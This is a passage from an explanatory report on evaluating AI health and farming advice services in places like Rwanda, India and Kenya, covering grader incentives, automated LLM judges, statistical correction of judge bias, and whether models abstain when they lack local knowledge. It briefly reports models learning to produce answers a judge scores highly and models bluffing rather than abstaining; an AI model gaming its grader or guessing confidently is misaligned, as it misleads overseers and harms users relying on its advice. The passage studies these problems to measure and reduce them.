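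The theory assumes that the group is large, that the other graders answer honestly, and that everyone starts from the same general beliefs and differs only in what they have since learned. Local panels often break these assumptions. The serum is better at rewarding knowledge that a minority shares than knowledge that only one person has. For example, if the nurse is the only one of 20 graders who knows about the clinic, 5% will say "unsafe". If the others predicted 10% out of habit, she scores ln(0.05/0.10), or −0.69, even though she is right.

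It also cannot identify the truth by itself. If an outdated manual leads more extension workers to answer with the wrong dose than their colleagues expect, that answer earns a high score.

### Answers that are surprisingly popular

The same two questions can help an evaluator choose between verdicts after grading. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, recommend choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

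The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be in the minority. "No", the correct answer, therefore gets more votes than predicted. In the grading example above, "unsafe" would win with 30% of the votes.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge. In one test, dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The rule did better than the other methods there too, but the 21.3% covers all the subjects and is not an estimate of how much the rule would help doctors.

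Graders of a good model may assume that an unfamiliar answer is safe because most of its answers are. Art professionals did something similar in a pricing test. Expensive works are rare, so professionals who were unsure guessed low, and voting counted that same guess many times over. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes for a high price instead of 50%.

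Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail when the group's evidence is incomplete or misleading. Graders could also manipulate it by predicting an artificially low share for the verdict they want to win. An AI advice service could sensibly use the rule to pick out answers for checking. When twice as many graders as expected call an answer unsafe, someone should find out what they know before the service sends the answer.

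### Do these payments work in practice?

The best field test is the experiment in Amravati, where Hussam and colleagues also offered some participants payments based on a small-group version of the truth serum. Few participants could have followed the mathematics, so surveyors told them that honest answers were likely to earn more. Participants predicted how others would rank a neighbour by dividing 20 coins between the possible ranks, a method that would also suit graders who are uncomfortable with percentages.

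According to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, honest participants could expect to earn about 100 rupees more than dishonest ones, or two-thirds of an average day's earnings. When a grant was at stake, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of what people said about their neighbours but did little for the accuracy of what they said about themselves. Letting neighbours see each other's rankings also had little effect when a grant was at stake.

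Roth and Rigol (2016), in *Paying for the Truth*, checked whether honesty earned respondents the most under this kind of payment, as the surveyors had promised. It did, given what respondents believed about other people's answers.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes another test, in which people said which brands and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. The serum heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the fake items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. An evaluator could similarly add a few replies that recommend an invented pesticide. A grader who approves them is either not reading carefully or unwilling to admit ignorance.

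None of these experiments involved health workers or extension staff grading advice. Ranking neighbours' incomes is also quite different from judging a treatment plan, because most people in Amravati already knew the people they were ranking and had little work to do. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, judged the evidence for them "sparse and generally weak", and did not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

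Lehmann is more positive about a simpler approach that Karger and colleagues tested with 1,284 online participants. Some participants earned more for forecasts close to those of a separate group of skilled forecasters. These participants were about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the real outcomes, and more accurate than those with no incentive. A project could pay graders for matching a small panel that had taken much longer over each answer. This would suit medical facts better than local conditions, which the panel may know less about than the graders.

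Most projects would probably do best to pay graders for their time, add a modest bonus for control items, and pay extra for a written reason when a grader reports a danger. The truth serum is worth trying on part of a large panel, with some questions with known answers included to check whether it helps.

### Consent, ownership and what people get back

Fair treatment also involves control over the material that people contribute. Rwanda's National Ethics Committee exempted the CHW study from review, and a committee at PATH decided that it was not research on human subjects. But the questions describe patients in detail. The published example gives a woman's age, weight and behaviour at a genocide commemoration, and her neighbours might recognise her from these details. A CHW can agree to share a question but cannot consent on the patient's behalf. Projects that collect such questions should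 ask patients for consent where possible, and remove or change identifying details before publication.

Rutunda and colleagues published the 524 questions used for grading, with their answers and scores. They gave the full dataset to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which implements health policy for the government and keeps the data on a secure system. Researchers can apply for access, and stakeholders assess whether each applicant offers a "fair value exchange", so that the people who produced the information benefit from its use. This follows the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics).

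This gives a Rwandan institution bargaining power with foreign companies that want the data. It also keeps most of the questions off the open internet, where developers could train on them. But outsiders cannot easily check or reuse the full dataset, and a government body could be slow to share data with researchers who criticise its programmes. The published terms do not define a fair exchange or guarantee CHWs a say in it. A project could settle both points before collecting data, for example by reserving places for CHWs on the committee that decides on access.

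In India, Hamna and colleagues worked through Karya, an organisation that tries to create well-paid digital work for people with few opportunities. Karya recruited the 15 workers and ran the data collection. At the standard rate, the workers' 810 questions would have cost only 8,100 rupees in total, or 540 rupees per worker, before payment for ratings. Hamna and colleagues also hoped to build lasting relationships with the civil-society organisations that advised them, rather than collect data once and leave.

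Contributors can also benefit directly from the answers. The Rwandan app showed CHWs whether nurses had accepted their questions, but Rutunda and colleagues do not describe sending them the clinicians' replies. Once a project has paid a doctor to answer a CHW's question and others to check the answer, sending it to the CHW costs almost nothing and may help them with their next patient.

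## Using automated judges to extend expert grading

Expert grading is affordable for a test of a few hundred answers but not for checking a service every day. Rwanda has about 60,000 CHWs. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each asked a chatbot one question per working day, checking the answers would cost over US$13 million a year, even at a tenth of the $9.17 per answer they paid their graders.

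An automated judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. The most expensive one tested on the Rwandan answers cost about 12 cents per answer, which would reduce the annual bill to roughly $1.8 million. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which reports that test, puts the judge's cost at a seventy-fifth of a doctor's. But the doctor's $9.17 probably covered all six answers to a question, in which case the judge cost about a twelfth as much per answer.

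### How a judge works

The evaluator gives the judge a question, an answer and the grading criteria, sometimes with a reference answer or a few graded examples. The judge returns a score, usually with a short justification. In the Rwandan test, the instructions included all 11 criteria, four examples of human scores and a warning not to reward length.

To validate a judge, evaluators have it grade answers that experts have already graded, then compare how often it agrees with the experts to how often the experts agree with each other. For example, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that a judge agreed with dietetics experts 64% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 75% of the time. In mental health, the rates were 60% and 72%.

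The mix of graded examples given to a judge can bias its grades. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given mostly accepted examples approved far more answers than people did. This raised a model's measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one test and 15.6 on another, while mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect. Using equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples removed the inflation. A project that picks its examples at random could easily end up with mostly accepted ones, because most of a good model's answers are acceptable.

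### Five judges and six Rwandan doctors

The Rwandan test compared five judges with the six doctors who had graded the answers. For each criterion, the researchers estimated the average scores each judge and the doctors would give. They called a judge equivalent if there was at least a 95% probability that its average was within 0.2 points of the doctors' on the five-point scale. They called it lenient or harsh if there was a 95% probability that its average was more than 0.2 points above or below the doctors'. They called any other result inconclusive.

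| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh on 8 criteria |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Lenient on 8 criteria |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |
| Panel, equal weights | 1 | Mixed |
| Panel, best weights | 5 | Mixed |

The panels averaged the judges' scores. The best panel gave most of the weight to Claude and Gemini. However, the researchers chose its weights to fit the same doctors' scores they used to test it, so it might do worse on new answers.

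Because the test compares averages, a judge could match the doctors on a criterion while disagreeing with them about which answers were good. Average agreement on individual answers, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges. These judges might therefore help to screen out a very bad model, but they were a poor guide to whether a particular answer was safe to send.

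All five judges failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score even though the doctors thought some were biased. Three of the judges also favoured long answers much more than the doctors did, although their instructions warned against this.

In Kinyarwanda, four of the judges moved further from the doctors' scores, by 0.05 to 0.24 points on average, although the result for Gemini was uncertain. GPT-OSS moved closer, and the panels changed little. These changes are fairly small and were measured on only about 100 questions. Few other studies cover such languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers on automated judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. It also found that researchers tended to trust the judges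 too much.

The doctors' scores are also an imperfect standard. Four of the six doctors had only three years of clinical experience, so an automated judge that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

### Why other tests gave different results

HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, did much better when measured against people. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, it agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement between two physicians. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

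The type of criteria probably explains much of the difference. In HealthBench, judges check whether an answer meets a specific requirement, while the Rwandan judges had to score general qualities such as reasoning from 1 to 5. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that criteria written for a particular question work better than general ones. However, physicians disagree so often that agreeing with them as well as they agree with each other is a low bar.

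In the Samiksha test, Hamna and colleagues compared two automated judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, with native speakers. The judges' scores were very stable but clustered near the top of the scale, while the speakers' scores were lower and more varied. The two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the speakers' scores, and the correlation with the speakers was weakest for helpfulness.

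Despite this, the average scores put the three tested models in broadly the same order. In pairwise comparisons, people and automated judges all ranked Llama 3.1 last, but people ranked Qwen3 above Sarvam-M and GPT-4o ranked them the other way round. An automated judge may therefore be able to identify a clearly worse model but not to choose between two good ones. The people were not medical experts, so their disagreement with the automated judges is weak evidence of whose medical judgement was better.

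Newer models may make better judges, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Rwandan comparison with the latest ones. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, but reliability varied a lot between tasks. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of answers from a chatbot that explains policies to students. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4's average score for whether the source text supported the answers was 1.67, compared with 1.63 from people. For correctness, its average was 1.44 and people's was 1.24, and agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.14).

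### Shared blind spots

A judge can miss an error because it learned from much the same text as the model it is grading. For example, ChatGPT's seed rate for transplanted rice in Kano was at least twice the local agent's. If the higher figure is common online, a judge may accept it as well. Adding judges from other companies may not help much, since Kohli found that models from different families make many of the same mistakes.

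A reference answer from a local expert makes the judge's task easier. If the judge is given the agent's seed rate, it only has to compare two quantities and doesn't need to know the local figure already. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used legal questions with official answers, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers the raters had marked wrong, but it rejected 15% of those they had marked correct, sometimes because an answer was right but not specific enough. For health advice, rejecting some good answers is usually safer than accepting bad ones.

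Other material from experts can also make an automated judge more accurate. *Artificial Authority* describes a GPT-4o judge that graded medical answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when its developers added examples graded by experts, and to 0.62 when they added detailed scoring guidelines. The judge also caught some mistakes that human reviewers had missed, such as including drugs that are not for asthma. But the developers repeatedly refined their instructions on only 94 cases, so the improvement may be smaller on other cases.

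The cost of relying on a reference answer is that the judge will also repeat its mistakes, such as an outdated dose.

Judges may also favour models related to them. In the Rwandan test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 66% greater odds of giving a higher score to answers from its own model family, and GPT-5 had 23% greater odds. The doctors showed an even stronger preference for answers by people. They gave the clinicians' answers lower scores on average, so this estimate presumably allows for other differences between the answers. Sarvam-M, however, preferred Qwen3's answers to its own. Still, it is easy to choose a judge from a different developer.

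The problem gets worse if developers use the judge's scores to improve their model. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that the model can then learn to produce answers the judge scores highly, until the scores stop measuring quality. A team that uses a judge during development should therefore have experts grade the final version.

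### Correcting the judge with a small expert sample

An evaluator can still use a biased judge by measuring the bias. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of 10,000 answers. Experts and the judge both grade another 300, chosen at random from the same service. On these, the judge accepts 88% and the experts accept 78%, so the judge is too generous by ten percentage points. The evaluator subtracts this from the judge's overall figure:

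**Corrected estimate** = 90% − (88% − 78%) = 80%

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its estimate is unbiased (right on average) however inaccurate the judge is. They also show that the method gives a narrower margin of error than the older approach of correcting for the judge's separate error rates on good and bad answers.

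The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual answers. Suppose the judge accepted 12% of the 300 answers that the experts rejected, and rejected 2% that they accepted. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the variance of the estimate has one part from the judge's grades and another from the expert sample:

(0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 10,000 + (0.14 − 0.10²) ÷ 300 = 0.00044

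Here 0.14 is the total rate of disagreement and 0.10 is the judge's bias. Taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.1 percentage points. The 300 expert grades alone would give an estimate of 78%, with a margin of 4.7 points. The 10,000 automated grades therefore add about as much precision as 90 more expert grades would, which is useful but much less than 10,000 expert grades would add.

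A more consistent judge would help more, because a predictable bias is easy to subtract, while errors in both directions add noise. If the judge were just as generous but never rejected an answer that the experts accepted, the margin would fall to about 3.4 points.

The method can do badly with very few expert grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15, which is enough for the software to report a result, but the margin of error would be very wide. The method also cannot correct a mistake that all the experts make, because it estimates the share of answers they would accept, not the share that are good.

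### Why each language and subject needs its own correction

Suppose 80% of the answers in the example are in English and 20% in Kinyarwanda, and the 300 expert grades are split the same way.

| | English | Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts, all answers | 90% | 90% |
| Judge accepts, expert sample | 88% | 88% |
| Experts accept, expert sample | 83% | 58% |
| Corrected estimate | 85% | 60% |

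The overall estimate is still 80% (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60). But an evaluator who applied the overall ten-point correction to Kinyarwanda would report that 80% of answers in that language were acceptable, instead of 60%. With only 60 expert grades, the margin of error for Kinyarwanda is at least 12 points, so the evaluator needs more expert grades there, even though it has less traffic.

A judge's accuracy can also vary by subject. Fisch and colleagues point out that a judge may do well on questions with a clear answer and badly on open-ended ones. In farming, it might be good at checking the dose of a common fertiliser but bad at checking whether a village shop sells it.

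The correction can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's accuracy with Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The judge scored 0.64 in maths and 0.18 in biology on one model's answers, but 0.67 and 0.53 on another's. In biology, using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores could make the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. A service that switches to a new model should therefore collect new expert grades before trusting its old correction.

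### Choosing which answers experts should grade

The number of expert grades a project can save depends on R², the share of the variation in experts' ratings that the judge's ratings predict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a study that would need 200 expert ratings without a judge, but only 65 with 2,000 automated ratings and an R² of 0.70. If the correlation between the judge's and experts' ratings were only 0.13, as in Samiksha, R² would be less than 0.02 and the study would still need about 197 expert ratings.

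Experts should spend more of their time on answers where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. In another of Kim's examples, the judge predicts expert ratings with an R² of 0.80 in one group of answers and 0.30 in another group of the same size. The cheapest design needs 33 expert ratings from the first group and 61 from the second. Compared with sampling the groups at the same rate, this approach usually saves a modest amount, and saved at most about 13% in the cases Kim examined.

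In the worked example, sending experts only the answers that the judge rejected would miss more than half of the bad ones. Of every 100 answers, the experts rejected 22, and the judge had accepted 12 of those 22.

Asking the judge how confident it is may not help either. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6 predict rolls of three-sided dice that might be weighted. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, but fell to almost zero when it was told only that the die was weighted. Its predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases.

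Lail then tested ways of choosing items on a set of sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. The most effective rule was to send people the items where the judge's prediction was least reliable, rather than those on which people disagreed. Choosing the items with the fewest human labels worked about as well and is much simpler. An advice service could try this with groups of similar questions, by sending experts more answers about a crop or disease they have rarely graded.

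These targeted choices can't simply replace the random sample, because the correction would then be based on unusually difficult answers. One solution is to give every answer a known chance of selection and weight the results to match, so that an answer with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that picks mostly items the judge is likely to get wrong but draws 10% of the sample at random from all items.

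For a small project, it is easier to split the expert grades into two sets. With 300 grades a month, the project could use 200 for random samples within each language and subject, and calculate the corrections only from those. The other 100 could go to answers that give a drug or pesticide dose, advise against a referral, or get different verdicts from two judges. This would show experts more of the answers that could do serious harm without distorting the estimate of the service's overall quality.

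## Whether a model can tell when it lacks local knowledge

Experts and automated judges mostly grade answers after people have received them. It would be safer if a service could detect, before replying, that the model's knowledge is too weak to answer a question well. It could then abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person. But abstention depends on a warning sign in the question or the model's output, and questions about local conditions often produce none.

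### Five kinds of unsupported question

A model can be out of its depth for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

| Reason | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | Which days is the village dispensary open? | Decline, or refer to someone who works there |
| Rule that varies by place | Which insecticide can I use on my rice? | Find out where the farmer is, then look up the local rule |
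| Information that has changed | When should I plant beans this season? | Look up the current forecast |
| Missing detail | How much of this medicine should I give? | Ask for the patient's age and weight |
| Poorly covered language | A spoken question in Gikuyu that the software garbles | Repeat back what it heard, or refer to a speaker |

Models' errors about rare facts are the best understood. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies which found that the rarer a concept is in a model's training data, the more likely the model is to make up facts about it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has had only its initial training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A dispensary's opening days are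 similar, because nobody can work them out from other facts.

A model may find it harder to tell that it lacks local knowledge when rules vary by place, because it may have plenty of training data on the subject from somewhere else. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* notes that advice on rice pests differs substantially between Bihar and western Kenya, which have different pests and regulations. A model that has learned the Bihar advice well knows a lot about rice pests, but its advice could still be wrong for a Kenyan farmer.

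Looking things up is the best remedy for information that changes. Collis and colleagues describe how a service would handle the question from the bean farmer in Embu. The software classifies it as a question about beans that needs weather data, and requests a forecast from an outside provider. The language model then finds the relevant planting calendar and writes a reply that fits the forecast. The model doesn't need to have learned anything about this year's rains, but the software has to classify the question correctly as one that depends on them.

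*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends that a chatbot ask where the user is when the rules depend on it, but acknowledges that frequent questions are a burden, particularly for newcomers who don't know the official terms. If the chatbot answers before asking, it should start by saying which country it has assumed. The HealthBench grades showed that physicians disagree about when a model should ask, so a service needs its own policy.

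### Signals that an answer is weak

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) lists the main ways of estimating a model's confidence. Some use the probabilities the model calculates, some compare repeated answers to the same question, and others have the model evaluate its answer or state its confidence.

The easiest test is to ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100, or to look at how firmly it words its answer. This needs no special access, but the results can be misleading. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English, and 18% were wrong in Mandarin. The newer GPT-5.6 was also badly overconfident in Lail's dice experiment.

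A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, multiplying them gives the whole answer a probability of about 0.50. But different wordings of the same answer, such as "mid-October", "around 15 October" and "the middle of October", split the probability between them, so a model can give each wording a low probability even when nearly all its likely answers mean the same thing. Some companies also don't give customers token probabilities.

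Semantic entropy gets around the problem of wording by comparing meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness that its answers can differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of a language model.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, p.
4. Calculate the entropy, which is higher when the answers are more spread out:

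**Semantic entropy** = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

Suppose a model answers the planting question ten times, giving October five times, November three times and March twice. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If the model answered October all ten times, the entropy would be zero. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement between them showed that it was guessing.

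A service that searches a library of documents can also check whether it found anything relevant. Search software usually ranks passages by how similar they are in meaning to the question. A passage about planting beans in Tanzania may rank very high for a farmer in Embu, so the service should also confirm that the document covers the right place, crop and season.

Finally, developers can train a model to decline, for example by training it to answer "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. The model may then decline similar questions, but this training does little to make it decline kinds of questions that the examples left out. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that simply adding an "abstain" option to multiple-choice medical questions also made most models measurably more uncertain.

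### A confident answer for the wrong place

All these signals can fail together. ChatGPT gave a seed rate for transplanted rice that was far too high for Kano. Suppose a model has learned that rate from many sources. It could state high confidence in the figure and give it a high probability. Ten repeated answers would agree, so the semantic entropy would be zero. A search might find a foreign manual that supports the figure, and a model trained to decline obscure questions would not treat this one as obscure.

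The signals fail because they measure how strongly the training data or the documents support an answer, regardless of where that support comes from. They can detect when a model has no answer, but they often miss when it has learned another region's answer.

Document search is the easiest signal to fix, because documents can carry labels. Fanuel, Mahmoud and Lakhotia (2025), in *AgriRegion*, warn that farming advice can be scientifically sound in one region and disastrous in another. Their system labels documents by location, restricts the library to material from verified local extension services and ranks material from the farmer's region first. If the library has nothing for that region, the service can refer the question. The labels must be detailed enough, though, because "Kenya" would not separate upper Embu from Kiambere.

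A model may also guess the user's location from the language of the question. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's emergency recommendations changed with the language. It proposes telling the model which country the patient is in, because the model applied suitable norms when it had this information. The study tested only one model, and it couldn't show which recommendations were right because it had no clinicians' answers for comparison. Language is a poor guide to location in East Africa, where a question in Swahili could come from Kenya or Tanzania.

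Graders can check for such assumptions. *WildSEEK* (2026) has a grading rule that fails an answer if it presents American agencies, laws or standards as the default when the question gives no sign of the user's country. An answer passes if it clearly states that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. A local project could write a similar rule for its own region, such as one that fails any answer giving a planting date without naming the area it applies to.

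The best recent evidence on regional differences comes from medicine. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, and had a language model turn the differences into 731 cases. They also wrote 630 cases about recently updated advice. Letting Gemini models search the web improved their results by 4.2 percentage points on the international cases and 4.6 points on the updated ones, but they still did much worse than when they were given the right guideline. A model that can search may therefore still fail to find or follow the rule for the right region.

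This is still far from village-level advice, because the international edition draws on British, European and other major guidelines. The study also measured whether models followed the right advice, not whether they could tell when they lacked it. No published study seems to have tested directly whether a model can tell that a farmer's or health worker's question needs knowledge of a particular district. The tests below measure related abilities, and good results on them would not show that a model will abstain when it lacks knowledge of Embu.

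### Why models guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues compare a model that guesses to a student bluffing in an exam. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests will produce models that guess. They also argue that adding a few tests that check for made-up facts won't help while the main tests still reward guessing.

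Subtracting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above:

**Break-even chance** = k ÷ (1 + k)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of four points, which might suit questions about drug doses better, that threshold rises to 80%.

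Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a penalty of one point. Their original test has 6,000 factual questions. The models cannot search for answers, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test's creator, the company Artificial Analysis, also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate, which is really a guessing rate:

**Guessing rate** = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not get fully right

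The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, which appeared in October and November 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort.

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

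GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% means that when the model could not give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong. The gap between the models is large enough that the choice of model matters a lot for abstention. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed far more often than Carbon, yet ranked above it on Artificial Analysis's general index.

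A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model the better choice either. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave 58 right answers and about five wrong ones, while Argon gave 48 right and about two wrong. Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true for pesticide doses but not for general questions about compost.

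The test also provides little evidence about local knowledge. Its six subject areas, which Jackson and colleagues chose partly for their share of American wages, include health but not agriculture. The questions have short, unambiguous answers and include all the necessary context, whereas farmers often leave it out of their questions.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*. The questions are of six types, including ones with missing context, false assumptions, and answers that may have changed since the model's training. As an example of missing context, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. Their definition of abstention includes partial answers that point out what is missing.

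Models nearly always abstained on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training two models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even though it made their answers to solvable problems more accurate. These models often made up the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

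The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. The low guessing rates of the Gemini 4 models show that a model with strong general ability can also abstain. Instructions that described when not to answer made models abstain more often without many more unnecessary refusals, so they are worth trying with any model. For a local service, the instructions could list the subjects that usually need a local source, such as planting dates, approved products and which clinics are open.

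### Confidence in other languages

If a model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, a service can set a confidence threshold, answer the questions that fall above it, and refer the rest. But a threshold that works in English may not work in Swahili.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested this with 25 current models that give a probability for each of several possible answers. They asked the same questions in each language, on tasks ranging from general knowledge to recognising harmful requests. For each model, they found the confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right in English, then applied it to 13 other languages. Only 90.6% of accepted answers were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate in both was about twice the 5% in English.

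This happened because accuracy outside English fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. Some gaps were much larger. When the models judged whether Swahili content was safe, their overconfidence was 11.6 points greater than in English. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) suggests that one cause is training on examples in widely used languages, which can make models much more confident in less common ones while hardly improving their accuracy.

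Resetting the threshold for each language helps. With 50 labelled questions per language, Du and colleagues got accuracy on new questions back up to 93.7%. With 200 they reached 94.7%, and 500 added only another 0.2 points. But the models then had to decline many more questions. At the 95% standard, they could answer 85% of the English questions but only 60% of the Tamil ones.

The labelled questions should come from people who speak the language. In all 23 comparisons, models scored higher on questions translated by a language model than on human translations of the same questions, so a team that tests with machine translations will probably overestimate how well its service works. Teams should also test the exact model they plan to use. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost at least 13.6 points of accuracy in Tamil, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7.

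These were general questions with known answers, so the study isolates the effect of language. If a farmer asks in Swahili about local seed, both the language and a gap in the model's local knowledge could make the answer worse. An evaluator who only translates English questions would miss the knowledge gap.

### Setting a threshold from experts' labels

Local experts can provide what the model's signals lack, which is a judgement that it should have referred a particular question. A team could use them to set a threshold as follows:

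1. Collect several hundred recent queries, with extra ones on local subjects. Have the model answer all of them, even those it would normally decline, and record its confidence signal for each.
2. Without showing the experts the signal, ask them whether each answer was fit to send or the model should have referred the question. They should also note what was missing, such as a current date or the patient's age.
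3. For each possible threshold, calculate how many queries the service would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong.
4. Choose a threshold, then check it on new queries.

"Should have been referred" and "wrong" are slightly different judgments. A model may get the planting week right by luck, and an expert could reasonably say it should have checked. Other answers are wrong because of a speech error, which calls for repeating the question rather than finding an agronomist. The team can use the experts' notes to separate these cases.

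Digital Green uses low model confidence as one way of choosing answers for expert review, but this method would miss high-confidence answers that apply to the wrong region. A random sample of local queries would include some of these answers.

The third step uses two measures:

**Coverage** = queries answered ÷ all queries

**Error among answered queries** = wrong answers given ÷ queries answered

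Suppose a service receives 1,000 queries, of which 800 are common and 200 depend on local conditions. For simplicity, the experts judge that the model should have referred a query only if it answered wrongly.

| | Common | Local | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong if the model answers everything | 40 (5%) | 80 (40%) | 120 (12%) |
| Referred by the threshold | 30 | 120 | 150 |
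| Wrong answers avoided | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Still answered | 770 | 80 | 850 |
| Wrong among those | 35 (4.5%) | 20 (25%) | 55 (6.5%) |
| Coverage | 96% | 40% | 85% |

Of the local answers that people still receive, 25% are wrong. The overall error rate falls from 12% to 6.5%, but it mostly reflects common queries, which make up about nine in ten of the answers.

The confidence signal is also not very good at identifying wrong local answers. It flagged 120 local queries, but the model would have answered half of them correctly. The signal therefore caught 60 errors, compared with about 48 for 120 local queries chosen at random.

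A cruder rule, referring every local query and answering every common one, would do better here. The service would refer 200 queries instead of 150, and its error rate would be 5%. It would need to recognise local queries, but experts could help by listing subjects such as planting dates, seed varieties and medicine stocks. Whether the extra 50 referrals are worthwhile depends on how many questions the staff can handle.

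The smaller group needs extra labels, as it does when correcting an automated judge. If 20 of 80 local answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 25%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 34%.

### ASHABot and its unanswered questions

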